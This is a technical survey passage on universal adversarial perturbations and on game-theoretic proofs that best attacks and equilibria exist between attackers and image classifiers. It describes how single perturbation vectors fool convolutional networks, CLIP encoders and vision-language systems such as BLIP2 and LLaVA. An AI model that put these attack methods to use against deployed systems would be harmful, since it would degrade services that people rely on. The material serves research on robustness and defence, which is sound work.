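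DM-UAP varies the network while it trains the vector v. For each batch, it first adjusts the network's parameters, within a small distance of their trained values, to lower the loss on the unaltered images. It then adjusts the images to lower the loss further, and finally changes v to raise it, so v has to work against many slightly different networks. The paper calls this a maximin method, but a maxmin attack has to work against the network that best resists v, and DM-UAP adjusts the network without using v. The extra steps increased the running time on VGG-16 to 2 hours 21 minutes.

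### The geometric explanation

It is surprising that such vectors exist. Let r(x) be the shortest perturbation that changes the label of x. This vector is normal to the decision boundary, meaning that it meets the boundary at a right angle.

In a space with d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random vector's length lies along any given normal to a decision boundary. To fool the network on most ImageNet images, a random vector must therefore be about √d times as long as r(x), a length that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put at roughly 20,000. Their universal perturbation for CaffeNet had a length of 2,000 and fooled the network on 85% of images, while random vectors of the same length fooled it on 10%. The normals at different images must have something in common, because if they pointed in unrelated directions, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random one.

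Across many images, a small number of directions accounted for most of the normals to the network's decision boundary. A random vector of length 2,000 built from the top 100 directions fooled the network on 38% of new images. Shared normals therefore explain a good part of the effect, but 38% is still far below the universal perturbation's 85%.

A follow-up paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turns the idea into two theorems. Both take the length of r(x) to be 1 for every image. The theorem for flat boundaries assumes that:

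- there is a subspace S with m dimensions such that the part of r(x) inside S has length at least 1 − η for almost every x;
- whenever a vector v of length at most ρ has a component of at least 1 along r(x), in either direction, x + v or x − v gets a new label;
- ρ = √(e·m) / (δ(1 − η)), where e ≈ 2.718.

The proof shows that there is a vector v of length ρ such that, for at least a share 1 − δ of images x, either x + v or x − v has a different label from x. It draws v at random from the vectors of length ρ in S. For any one image, the probability that the component of v along r(x) is too small to change the label is at most δ. A random v therefore works for at least 1 − δ of the images on average, so some particular v must do at least as well.

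The theorem is weaker than the experimental results in two ways. First, the attacker has to choose between v and −v for each image, which a universal perturbation doesn't allow. With a flat boundary between two equally common classes, as in the example with four points, one vector can fool at most half of the inputs. Second, the theorem permits very long vectors. For a linear classifier with L classes, m is L − 1, so with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, δ = 0.2 and η = 0, ρ is about 260. The vectors in the CaffeNet experiment were only about 40 times as long as r(x), assuming about 150,000 pixel values per image. The paper acknowledges this limitation, since m is typically even larger for deep networks.

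Curved boundaries remove both difficulties. Suppose that, in the plane containing r(x) and v, the region where x keeps its label lies inside a disk of radius R, with x at distance 1 from the nearest edge. A step in either direction at right angles to r(x) leaves the disk after a distance of √(2R − 1), which is 3 for R = 5. Such a step would never reach a flat boundary.

The theorem for curved boundaries makes no assumption about the normals. It needs a subspace S with m dimensions such that, for almost every x, a random direction from S has a probability of at least 1 − β of giving a boundary with curvature κ or more in this plane. The quadratic approximation of the boundary must also hold out to distance ρ. Then some single vector of length at most

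ρ = (1/κ) √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) + 1/√κ

fools the classifier on at least a share 1 − δ − β of images. With κ = 0.1, m = 100 and δ = 0.2, ρ is about 5.3. A larger m gives a smaller bound, because a random vector from a bigger subspace is more nearly at right angles to any particular r(x).

The paper tested this on LeNet, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10. It used 100 images to compute the directions in which the boundary curves most on average. On new images, the boundary still curved the right way along these directions. Random vectors from the subspace they span fooled the network on nearly 85% of images, about the same rate as the original algorithm reached with at least 2,000 images. Random vectors built from the normals fooled it less often.

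This result strongly supports the theory, which predicted an untried way of building universal perturbations that turned out to work. However, the theorem requires a stronger property than average curvature, and LeNet is a very small network. For the larger CaffeNet, the paper shows that the boundary curves strongly along a universal perturbation and is nearly flat along random directions. The curved directions also overlap between networks, which would explain why universal perturbations transfer from one network to another. Because there are many curved directions, training a network to resist a few perturbations leaves others that still work.

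### The feature explanation

Another explanation is that the network detects the vector as a pattern in its own right, and responds to it more strongly than to the image. This fits the original experiments, in which GoogLeNet gave most altered images one of a few "dominant" labels.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues compared the logits VGG-19 produced for a photograph, a universal perturbation designed to produce the label "sea lion", and the sum of the two. The logits for the sum followed those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those of the photograph. When the perturbation was instead tailored to the photograph, the logits for the sum correlated more strongly with the photograph's. The researchers concluded that a universal perturbation contains features and that images act as noise on top of them. Universal perturbations with no chosen target label dominated the images less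 strongly.

If images are only noise, the attacker shouldn't need the network's training data. The team therefore computed targeted vectors from unrelated collections of photographs and tried them on ImageNet. Vectors computed from Pascal VOC, a collection made for object detection, made VGG-16 output the chosen label on 74.7% of images, averaged over eight target labels. Vectors from Places365, a collection of scenes, did so on 73.4%. Both results were close to those with ImageNet's own training images. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the images used to compute the vectors have to look something like photographs.

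*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) found more evidence that the vectors contain recognisable features. When the researchers cut random patches from a vector and tested each alone, the most effective patches were those that looked most like the target class, such as a bird's head. The vectors also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways, whereas the effect of perturbations tailored to one image fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

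They then asked how useful these features are for recognising real images. They gave each training image a random new label, added a perturbation that pushed a network towards that label, and trained a fresh network on the result. Only the perturbation connected each image with its new label. On ordinary images in ten classes, the fresh network was right 74.5% of the time if each perturbation was tailored to a single image and 23.2% if the perturbations were universal, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell as each perturbation had to work on more images, to 34.3% for 16 images and 19.1% for 256.

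A universal perturbation can control the predictions of the network it was built for and still contain little of what distinguishes real birds from real cars. Tests on other networks support this. Zhang, Benz and colleagues built a "sea lion" perturbation for VGG-16 that produced that label on 82.9% of images. The same perturbation produced the label on 13.7% of images on the closely related VGG-19, but on at most 0.03% on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, although it still changed between 37% and 54% of those three networks' predictions.

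The geometric and feature explanations are compatible, since a direction in which many boundaries curve may also be one that the network uses as a feature. One way to tell them apart would be to subtract the vector v instead of adding it. If v fools the network because of curvature, −v should fool it about as often, but the feature explanation gives no reason to expect this.

### Image-text encoders and other recent targets

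The strongest recent results concern CLIP, whose encoders turn images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are similar when an image and caption match. Huang and colleagues look for the vector v that makes the embedding of x + v as different as possible from that of x, on average over images and stand-in encoders. The method needs no labels. They limited v to a radius of 12/255, used ImageNet images, and tested v on nine CLIP encoders that they had not used to build it.

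Their success rate is the relative fall in a task's score, not a fooling rate. For example, a 60% success rate would cut an encoder's accuracy from 70% to 28%. The table shows how the rate (in per cent, averaged over the nine encoders) grows with the number of stand-ins available.

| Stand-in encoders | Classifying ImageNet | Classification, average of eight datasets | Finding the caption for an image |
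|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2 | 48.4 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 56.0 | 69.2 | 63.7 |
| 32 | 62.8 | 73.6 | 70.1 |
| 64 | 63.4 | 75.6 | 71.8 |

The best earlier method averaged 51.6% on the eight datasets. Most of the gain seems to come from having many different encoders, though the paper mainly credits the rule that favours the encoders v has fooled least. Going from one stand-in to 16 added about 21 points, while choosing among the 16 at random gave 66.9%, only 2.3 points below the rule. Using one of the 16 at each step took 0.3 GPU-days, against 8 for using all of them, with similar success.

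The results varied across systems that attach a language model to an image encoder. When these systems captioned MSCOCO photographs, the same vector cut BLIP2's score by 64.1% and OpenFlamingo's by 53.3%, but LLaVA's and MiniGPT-4's by less than 30%. All four are small open models from around 2023, so it is unclear how far these results apply to the much larger systems now in use.

These vectors look like buildings mixed with scraps of text, even though the attack had no target label. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures yield vectors that resemble those pictures. Both observations fit the feature explanation.

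The early experiments used convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, but many current encoders are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and compare them with one another. Huang and colleagues found that vectors built on convolutional encoders do poorly against transformers, while vectors built on transformers work better against convolutional encoders. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) also notes the limits of universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues built vectors on a transformer called ViT-B and tried them on five convolutional networks. DM-UAP had an average fooling rate of 54.6%, against 40.5% for plain gradient ascent. They also tested defences that clean up an image before classification. After JPEG compression, DM-UAP still averaged 80.1%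 and gradient ascent 67.7%. After DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and removes it with a generative model, the figures were 39.7% and 37.8%.

Two papers from 2026 extend the single perturbation to other kinds of input. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* combines one image perturbation with one replacement word that the attacker puts into every caption. The attacker learns both on a stand-in model, to use against models and datasets they have never seen. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* attacks systems that follow an object through a video by storing what it looked like in earlier frames. The perturbation corrupts that memory, whether the user picked out the object with a box, a point, a mask or words. The attacker needs full access to the model while computing the perturbation but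 none afterwards. The attack may work less well on older systems that have no such memory.

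## Proving that a best attack on a class exists

A maxmin attack has the highest guaranteed payoff of any attack on the class, but the definition doesn't ensure that one exists. Suppose an attacker may move an input by any distance strictly less than 0.6, and a longer move always raises the loss. Then every attack can be improved by moving the input slightly further, so no attack is best. An existence theorem rules out such cases. Which theorem applies depends on who moves first, whether the data are a finite sample, whether the players may randomise and whether the loss is continuous.

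### The attacker leads on a finite sample

The easiest case is the game in which the attacker leads by altering N images, which Gao and colleagues call the universal adversary game. Let x̄ᵢ be the altered version of image xᵢ, n the number of values in an image, and K the number of parameters in θ, each between −E and E. If A stands for the whole list of altered images, the payoff is

φ(θ, A) = (1/N) Σ L(f_θ(x̄ᵢ), yᵢ)

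The proof rests on compactness. A set of lists of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains all its limit points, and a continuous function on such a set always reaches a highest and a lowest value. Both players choose from compact sets here. The defender's set is a box with K dimensions, and the attacker's combines N balls of radius ε, edges included. The payoff is continuous because the scores vary continuously with the image and the parameters, and the loss varies continuously with the scores. Three steps then lead to a best attack:

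1. Fix an attack A. The payoff is a continuous function of θ on the box, so it reaches a lowest value m(A). This is the payoff that A guarantees.
2. Show that m(A) varies continuously with A. Let c be a number such that moving every altered image by at most d changes the payoff of any network in the class by at most cd. Take two attacks A and A′ whose images differ by at most d, and let θ′ be the defender's best response to A′. Then m(A) ≤ φ(θ′, A) ≤ φ(θ′, A′) + cd = m(A′) + cd. The same argument with A and A′ exchanged gives m(A′) ≤ m(A) + cd.
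3. Since m is continuous on the attacker's compact set, it reaches its highest value at some A*, which is a maxmin attack.

Gao and colleagues replace these steps with a general theorem that a Stackelberg game has an equilibrium if both strategy sets are compact and the payoff is continuous. They also prove that a suitable c exists. For cross-entropy and the margin loss, it is √2 times √n times the largest possible product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the most it can stretch its input. For CIFAR-10 and ten layers that can each double the length of their input, c is about 80,000. By this bound, moving every pixel value by 1/255 could change the payoff by more than 300. So c is enough to prove that a best attack exists, but it is too large to help judge how close a computed attack comes to the best one.

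The bound on the weights matters more to the defender than to the attacker. With unlimited weights and cross-entropy, doubling the last layer of a network that labels every altered image correctly always lowers its loss, so the defender has no best response. The attacker can still define m(A) as the infimum, the greatest number that no network's loss falls below. An infimum of continuous functions is upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point is never lower than the limit of its values at points approaching it. Such a function reaches a maximum on a compact set, so a best attack exists. With unlimited weights and the margin loss, doubling the last layer doubles the loss. If any network has a negative average loss on the altered images, the defender can therefore lower the payoff without limit, which makes the payoff useless.

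Computers store pixel values with finite precision, so an image has finitely many possible attacks, and one of them must be best. At a radius of 8/255, for example, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has at most 17 allowed settings, so the image has at most about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions. The theorem is still useful because attack algorithms treat pixel values as continuous, and it shows that the continuous problem has a solution they can approach.

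The proof relies heavily on the zero-sum assumption, which ensures that all the defender's best responses to an attack give the attacker the same payoff. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (Liu, Wang and Gao, 2024) studies a game without this property. The attacker again moves first, but alters the training images and wants the resulting network to do badly on unaltered ones. Two networks may fit the altered training set equally well but perform very differently on unaltered images, so a tiny change in the attack can switch the victim from one to the other and make the attacker's payoff jump. Liu and colleagues therefore let the victim end up with any network whose training loss is within a small margin of the lowest, and credit the attacker only with the result against the one that does best on unaltered images, which ensures that a best attack exists.

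### From a sample to a distribution

Gao and colleagues asked whether a best attack exists for a data distribution, but the universal adversary game covers only a sample. The best attack on a sample can differ greatly in strength from the best attack on the distribution, because a large network can memorise the sample. *Mathematical Theory of Adversarial Deep Learning*, a 2023 workshop paper by the same group, describes networks that robustly memorise any N inputs of n numbers each, using a number of parameters proportional to Nn. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, Nn is about 154 million. If the class contains such a network and the radius is small enough, no attack on the sample can guarantee any errors, though the network may still fail on attacked images from outside the sample.

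The natural way to write an attack on a distribution is as a function A that gives each input x its own change A(x). This form works well when the defender moves first, because the problem splits into a separate search for each input, over a single compact ball. Gao and colleagues use this split to prove that adversarial training has a best solution for a distribution.

When the attacker leads, the problem doesn't split into a separate problem for each input, so the attacker has to compare whole functions. The set of all such functions is not compact. For example, if the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, an attack Aₖ can divide this range into 2ᵏ equal strips and move inputs up by ε in the odd strips and down by ε in the even ones. Any two of these attacks differ by 2ε at some input, so no subsequence of A₁, A₂, A₃, … converges to a function. Without compactness, the guaranteed payoff may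 approach a ceiling that no attack reaches.

As the strips get narrower, Aₖ behaves more and more like a coin toss, with half the inputs near any x moving up and half moving down. The sequence does have a limit if the attacker may move inputs at random. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes an attack as a distribution Q of altered inputs and their labels. It must be possible to get Q from the data distribution by moving inputs no further than ε, but inputs that start at the same point may go to different places.

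Meunier and colleagues prove that the set of allowed distributions is compact under weak convergence, in which a sequence of distributions converges to Q when the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under Q. Because inputs move at most ε, no probability can escape to infinity, so every sequence of allowed distributions has a subsequence that converges to some distribution. This limit is also allowed, because a limit of moves no longer than ε is itself no longer than ε.

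The rest of the proof follows the finite case. If the loss is bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input, then the average loss of any one network is upper semicontinuous in Q. The infimum over all networks is also upper semicontinuous, so it reaches its maximum at some Q*. Therefore, if the attacker may randomise, a best attack exists for any data distribution and any class of networks, with or without a bound on the weights.

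An example from the paper shows that a randomised attack can guarantee a higher error rate than any function can. Half of the data are negative inputs at 0, and a quarter each are positive inputs at −1 and at 1. The attack radius is 1. The class contains two classifiers, f₁, which predicts "positive" only below −1/2, and f₂, which does so only above 1/2. The attacker moves all positive inputs to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong. A function must move all the negative inputs to the same point, because they all start at 0. If it moves them to 1, f₁ still labels them correctly, and if it moves them to −1, f₂ does, so a function guarantees an error rate of only 1/2. A randomised attack can send half of the negative inputs each way. Both classifiers then mislabel half of them, and the guaranteed error rate rises to 3/4.

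### Both players move at once

If neither player sees the other's choice, the solution is a Nash equilibrium. Glicksberg's theorem, which extends von Neumann's result to infinite strategy sets, guarantees that a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if both sets of pure strategies are compact and the payoff is continuous. The distributions over a compact set form a compact, convex set (any blend of two members is also a member), and the average payoff is linear in each player's distribution. Gao and colleagues apply the theorem to networks with bounded weights and a finite sample, where both conditions hold.

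For a general data distribution, they obtain a mixed equilibrium only by assuming that the attacker has exactly one best attack on every network in the class. This assumption can't hold throughout the class, although they describe it as true in the generic case. If all parameters are zero, the network gives every input the same scores, and all attacks tie. Their networks also use ReLU units, which output zero when the number coming in is negative. Sufficiently negative biases switch off every unit in a hidden layer for all inputs, which again makes the network constant. Small changes to the parameters leave the units off, so these constant networks fill a region of positive volume in the parameter box.

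The theorem by Meunier and colleagues makes the assumption unnecessary. Let μ be a distribution over classifiers, and let the loss lie between 0 and some fixed bound and be upper semicontinuous in the input. Then

inf over μ of max over Q of E[L] = max over Q of inf over μ of E[L]

where E averages over both the classifier and the altered inputs. The attacker always has an optimal Q*. If the set of parameters is compact and the loss is also lower semicontinuous in the parameters (its value at a limit is never above the limit of its values), the defender has an optimal μ* too, and the pair is an exact equilibrium. Without this condition, the defender can still come as close to the optimum as it likes. Networks of a fixed architecture with bounded weights and a continuous loss meet both conditions on bounded inputs, once a constant has been added to the margin loss to keep it from going negative.

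The equality also means that it doesn't matter to an attacker whether the target randomises. A defender who replies to a known Q gains nothing by mixing networks, so Q* guarantees the full value of the game against each individual network in the class.

Bose and colleagues prove a result in which the defender doesn't need to randomise. They assume that the loss is convex in the scores, as cross-entropy and the margin loss are, that the attacker may use any random rule within the radius, and that the class is convex, so that averaging the scores of two classifiers in the class gives another member. For any altered input, the averaged classifier's loss is then no higher than the average of the two losses, so the defender can replace a random choice between classifiers with one classifier that averages their scores. They use Ky Fan's minimax theorem to show that swapping the minimum and the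 maximum doesn't change the value.

The class of all measurable functions and the class of linear classifiers applied to fixed features of the input both meet the convexity condition, but networks of a fixed architecture don't. For example, one network with a single input and a single ReLU unit computes max(0, x), and another computes max(0, −x). Their average is |x|/2, which has a slope on both sides of zero and therefore needs two units. Bose and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't cover such networks. They argue that networks can still come near the equilibrium, because large ones can approximate almost any function and form a set that is "almost convex". A proof along these lines would give only an approximate equality.

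Equal values don't guarantee an equilibrium, because each player must also have a strategy that attains the value. If the defender can choose any measurable function and the loss is cross-entropy, there may be no best classifier. When the altered inputs of the two classes never overlap, the defender can always lower the loss further by scaling up the scores.

For linear classifiers, both players can even use pure strategies at equilibrium. In the earlier example of four points on a line, the positives are at 0.5 and 1, the negatives are at −0.5 and −1, and the radius is 0.6. Here the attacker can move each point separately, the class consists of the scores wx for any number w, and the loss is cross-entropy. The attacker moves both positives left by 0.6 and both negatives right by 0.6, so the positives land at −0.1 and 0.4 and the negatives at 0.1 and −0.4. The defender's best response is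 w ≈ 4.3, with an average loss of about 0.55. The same attack is the attacker's best response to any positive w, so neither player gains by changing. Bose and colleagues show that this holds for linear classifiers in any number of dimensions when every weight of the best response is nonzero. The attacker moves the means of the two classes towards each other, and this one fixed attack is the best against the whole class.

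Pal and Vidal found a different kind of equilibrium in 2020, in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. Their classifier is fixed, and the defender adds its own perturbation to the input after the attacker has changed it. If the decision boundary is flat around each input, an attack that takes one step along the gradient and a defence that adds random noise form an equilibrium. Flatness is a strong assumption, given evidence from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that boundaries curve sharply in many directions shared between images.

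### Games without a pure equilibrium

People usually deploy one fixed network, so it matters whether a pure equilibrium exists. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that none exists in a two-label game where the defender may classify by the sign of any continuous function. Their attacker incurs a penalty, either for the share of inputs it moves or for the average distance it moves them, so it leaves an input alone if the attack can't change the prediction.

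The proof shows that no pair of choices by the attacker and defender is stable. With a penalty on the share of inputs moved, the attacker moves across the boundary all positive inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that lie within ε of it. This leaves only negative inputs in a strip on the positive side, so the defender's best response is to relabel the strip as negative. This shifts the boundary, and the old attack now moves inputs that no longer need moving or can no longer cross. The same thing happens whatever classifier the players start from.

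The penalty is essential to this result. Pinot and colleagues give a pure equilibrium for the game without it. In their example, positive and negative inputs follow two bell curves on a line, and the attacker moves every input towards the midpoint by the full radius. This brings the curves closer together but leaves the best boundary at the midpoint, so neither player gains by changing strategy. They call this equilibrium trivial and consider it unrealistic for an attacker to have no reason to spare any input. But the usual definition of an attack has a radius and no penalty, so their theorem doesn't show that the standard game lacks a pure equilibrium. The standard game has one in the bell-curve example but not in the example of two classifiers that each resist one of two changes.

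On transfer, Pinot and colleagues also conclude that an attack meant for an unknown classifier must always guarantee strictly less than one tailored to a known classifier. This follows from the absence of an equilibrium only if both players can reach their values. It fails, for instance, in a game where the attacker names any number below 1 and receives it as its payoff, whatever the defender does. This game has no equilibrium, because a higher number is always available, yet both values are 1.

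The second theorem supports randomised classifiers. For any classifier h₁, let h₂ be the defender's best response to the attacker's best attack on h₁. A defender who uses h₁ with high enough probability and h₂ otherwise has a strictly lower worst-case payoff than one who uses h₁ alone. The mixture exposes the defender to some attacks that work only on h₂, but every attack that fools just one of the two classifiers succeeds only part of the time.

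The experiment that accompanied this theorem is less convincing. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, an adversarially trained network labelled 42% of attacked images correctly. A mixture that used such a network 80% of the time, and a second network trained on attacked images 20% of the time, reached 55%. But if the mixture's first network was about as robust as the one tested alone, an attacker could target only that network and reduce the mixture's accuracy to about 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%, even if the second network labelled every image correctly. In that case, the attack in the experiment was not the strongest available, and 55% overstates the mixture's robust accuracy.

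Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures more directly, by alternating between attacking the current mixture, updating its networks and updating their probabilities. This improved on single-network adversarial training by a little over 1%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Randomising can help a lot in small examples, but these experiments with real networks give little evidence of a large gain.

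### When the payoff is the error rate

The theorems for continuous losses don't cover the error rate, which jumps when an input crosses a decision boundary. But a best pure attack still exists for a finite sample. With N images, a single network's error rate can only be 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. A pure attack's guaranteed error rate is also one of these N + 1 numbers, so some pure attack has the highest guaranteed error rate.

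For a distribution, or for mixed strategies, the error rate can take any value between 0 and 1, and the existence proof depends on how the error rate counts ties between scores. Meunier and colleagues count a tie as an error. If a sequence of mislabelled inputs converges, the classifier either mislabels the limit or gives it tied scores, so the limit counts as an error too. This makes the zero-one loss upper semicontinuous in the input for any network with continuous activations, which is enough for an attack distribution with the highest guaranteed error rate to exist.

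The same convention can leave the defender without a best classifier. Let the scores be wx + b with w and b between −1 and 1, where inputs with positive scores are classified as positive, and let the attack radius be 0.1. Half of the data are negative inputs at 0, and the rest are positive inputs spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. Consider the classifier x − t, which has its boundary at t. The attacker can move the negative inputs to 0.1, so the defender needs t > 0.1 to classify them correctly. The attacker can also move the positive inputs down by 0.1, so the classifier misclassifies those between 0.2 and t + 0.1. As t falls towards 0.1, the error rate under attack falls towards 0, but at t = 0.1 the attacked negative inputs are tied and the error rate jumps to at least 1/2. For every classifier in the class, therefore, another has a lower error rate under attack. The defender can only approach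 the value of the game, which is why Meunier and colleagues guarantee an approximate equilibrium for the error rate and an exact one only under extra conditions, such as a finite class.

The failure in this example comes from the restricted class. A rule that predicts "positive" when x exceeds 0.1 and "negative" otherwise has an error rate of 0 under attack. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) gives general conditions under which some classifier achieves the lowest possible error rate under attack, if the defender may use any measurable rule. Frank and Niles-Weed later proved existence and minimax theorems for the continuous losses used in place of the error rate in training, again for two labels and unrestricted classifiers. Neither result guarantees that a best classifier exists within a given architecture.

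### The margin loss and robust accuracy

A continuous loss avoids these difficulties, but the attacker and the defender usually care about errors. Gao and colleagues try to connect the loss to errors with a theorem about adversarial training, but the theorem is false as stated. According to the theorem, a network in the class with the lowest possible average of worst-case margin losses also has the highest robust accuracy in the class. They conclude that adversarial training with the margin loss is a provably optimal defence. Four data points are enough for a counterexample to the theorem.

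Let the scores again be wx + b with w and b between −1 and 1, and let the radius be 0.02. There are positive inputs at 0.1, 1 and 1, and a negative input at 0. The margin loss is −(wx + b) for a positive input and wx + b for a negative one, and the attacker can raise each by 0.02|w|. The average worst-case loss is therefore

−0.525w − 0.5b + 0.02|w|

which is lowest at w = b = 1. The table compares this classifier with another in the same class.

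| Input | Correct label | Worst-case loss for w = b = 1 | Worst-case loss for w = 1, b = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | positive | −1.08 | −0.03 |
| 1 | positive | −1.98 | −0.93 |
| 1 | positive | −1.98 | −0.93 |
| 0 | negative | 1.02 | −0.03 |
| Average loss | | −1.005 | −0.48 |
| Robust accuracy | | 75% | 100% |

The classifier with the lowest loss mislabels the negative input even without an attack. Raising b by 1.05 lowers the loss on each of the three positive inputs by 1.05 and raises it by the same amount on the negative input, so the average loss falls even though the prediction for the negative input becomes wrong. This happens because the margin loss keeps falling as scores rise on inputs that the classifier already labels correctly. The example meets the theorem's conditions because a one-layer network with two scores and all parameters between −1/2 and 1/2 has exactly these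 differences between its scores.

The first part of the proof correctly shows that, against a fixed network, an attack that maximises the margin loss also causes as many errors as possible. The last step assumes that the network that minimises the average margin loss also minimises the error rate, but nothing earlier in the proof supports this.

*Mathematical Theory of Adversarial Deep Learning* repeats the claim in its abstract. Liu and colleagues make a similar remark about attacks on training data, but their formal statement uses a different loss for the attacker, which is −1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. The average of this loss is the negative of the accuracy, so the formal statement doesn't rely on the faulty step.

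Capping the reward for confidence partly repairs the theorem. If every worst-case margin loss below −0.03 is replaced with −0.03, the second classifier in the table has an average loss of −0.03, the lowest possible, and any other classifier that matches it must also label all four inputs correctly under attack. The same reasoning works whenever some network in the class labels all the data correctly under attack, with a margin at least as large as the cap. If no network does, the lowest capped loss and the highest robust accuracy may still belong to different networks.

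The mismatch also affects an attacker that leads. Take three positive inputs at 0.1 and three negative inputs at −0.1, with a radius of 0.2 and the same class of scores wx + b. One attack moves all six inputs to 0. Another moves the negative inputs to 0, two of the positive inputs to 0.05 and the third to −0.1. Both attacks give the positive and negative inputs the same average, so the average margin loss is 0 for every w and b. No attack can guarantee a higher loss, because the defender can always get 0 by choosing w = b = 0, so both are maxmin attacks for the margin loss. But the first attack guarantees an error rate of at least 1/2, because every classifier in the class must give all six inputs the same label. A classifier with its boundary at 0.025 gets only one of the six wrong under the second attack.

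## Checking whether a shared perturbation can be the best attack

The best attack on a class of classifiers may need a separate perturbation for each input, or even a random one. An attacker would rather compute one vector and add it to every input. Whether such a vector can be the best attack depends on what the defender can do after learning it.

### Subtracting a known vector

Choi and Farnia study a game in which the attacker picks one vector v of Euclidean length at most ε, and the defender then picks any classifier in a class F. They assume that F is closed under shifts. This means that if F contains f, then for every vector b it also contains the classifier that gives x the scores f(x + b). The payoff that v guarantees is

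m(v) = min over f in F of (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ + v), yᵢ)

Under this assumption, m(v) = m(0) for every v. Let f be the best classifier on the unaltered inputs. F also contains g(x) = f(x − v), and g(xᵢ + v) = f(xᵢ), so m(v) ≤ m(0). Conversely, if g is the best classifier against v, then F contains f(x) = g(x + v), which has the same loss on the unaltered inputs as g has on the perturbed ones, so m(0) ≤ m(v).

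Every vector is therefore a maxmin attack, including the zero vector, and a larger radius doesn't help the attacker.

For example, suppose positive points lie at 1, negative points lie at −1, and the radius is 0.3. The class consists of the scores wx + b with w between −1 and 1 and any b, so it is closed under shifts, because shifting the input only changes b. With cross-entropy loss and no attack, the best classifier is w = 1, b = 0, and its average loss is 0.313. If the attacker adds 0.3 to every point, the points land at 1.3 and −0.7. The defender sets b = −0.3, which moves the threshold from 0 to 0.3, and the loss is 0.313 again.

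### Equilibria with a fixed vector

Choi and Farnia also state that the game has no Nash equilibrium in which the attacker plays a nonzero fixed vector. Their proof shows only that at any equilibrium with a fixed vector, all allowed vectors have the same payoff against the defender's strategy, and that this payoff is no higher than the lowest loss the defender could reach without an attack. Suppose that v* and a defender strategy p*, which may be mixed, form an equilibrium. Since p* is a best response to v*, the payoff is m(v*), which equals m(0). No allowed vector has a higher payoff against p*, because v* is a best response, and none has a lower one, because every vector has a payoff of at least m(0) against any defender strategy.

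Such an equilibrium exists in the example if the payoff is the error rate instead of cross-entropy. A classifier with its threshold at 0 labels every point correctly after any shift of up to 0.3. This classifier and the vector 0.3 therefore form an equilibrium, although the attack causes no errors.

With cross-entropy, the example has no equilibrium with a fixed vector. The loss of any classifier with w ≠ 0 is strictly convex in v, so it can't be the same for all allowed vectors, and a classifier with w = 0 is never a best response. The attacker can guarantee a higher loss by tossing a coin and adding either 0.3 or −0.3 to all the points. The defender then doesn't know which number to subtract, and the lowest loss it can reach is 0.322. Pérolat and colleagues treat the single-vector problem as a simultaneous-move game and look for a solution with an extension of fictitious play, a method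 in which each player repeatedly responds to the other's past choices.

### When the defender cannot subtract

Choi and Farnia say their assumption applies to multi-layer networks but don't check it for particular architectures. The assumption holds if the first layer is fully connected and has unbounded biases. Such a layer computes Wx + c, and replacing c with c − Wv cancels the perturbation v exactly.

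The assumption can fail when the parameters are bounded. If every parameter must lie between −E and E, as in the existence proof of Gao and colleagues, a bias already at E can't increase. In the example, suppose b must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Against a shift of 0.3, the defender can move the threshold only to 0.1, so the vector now has a small effect, raising the guaranteed loss from 0.313 to 0.317.

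The theorem also doesn't cover convolutional networks, because a convolutional filter has one bias for the whole image, while a universal perturbation varies from pixel to pixel, so changing the bias generally can't cancel it. All the networks in Choi and Farnia's ImageNet experiments are convolutional. The theorem's conclusion still roughly holds if the defender knows v, because the defender can subtract v before the image reaches the network. This doesn't work perfectly if the attacker has to clip pixel values to the range that an image file can store, since clipping destroys information.

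The theorem's main limit is that it assumes the target is set after the attack and can subtract the perturbation. A target trained before the attack can't do this, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the high fooling rates that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured on other networks.

The same team also tested a defender who knows some vectors but not the next one. They trained the network VGG-F for five more passes through the data, adding one of ten precomputed perturbations to each image with probability 1/2. A new vector built against the retrained network changed 76.2% of the predictions, compared with 93.7% for the original network. The attacker here builds the new vector after the defender retrains, so the retraining could not target it.

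### One vector for each class

The defender can undo a common shift because such a shift moves both classes in the same direction. If the attacker instead moves positive points by −0.3 and negative points by 0.3, they land at 0.7 and −0.7. The gap between the classes shrinks from 2 to 1.4, and changing the threshold can't widen it. The best classifier is still w = 1, b = 0, but its loss is now 0.403. No allowed attack gives this classifier a higher loss, so the attack is the best one on the whole class.

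The equilibrium that Bose and colleagues found for linear classifiers works in the same way. Let y be 1 or −1, let the score be w·x, and let the attacker have a radius ε in the maximum norm. For a given w, the attacker does the most damage by moving each entry of x by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers y(w·x), the lead of the correct label, by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The reduction is the same for every x. The defender's best weights w* therefore minimise

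E[ ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁)) ]

If no entry of w* is zero, the best attack replaces x with

x − yε sign(w*)

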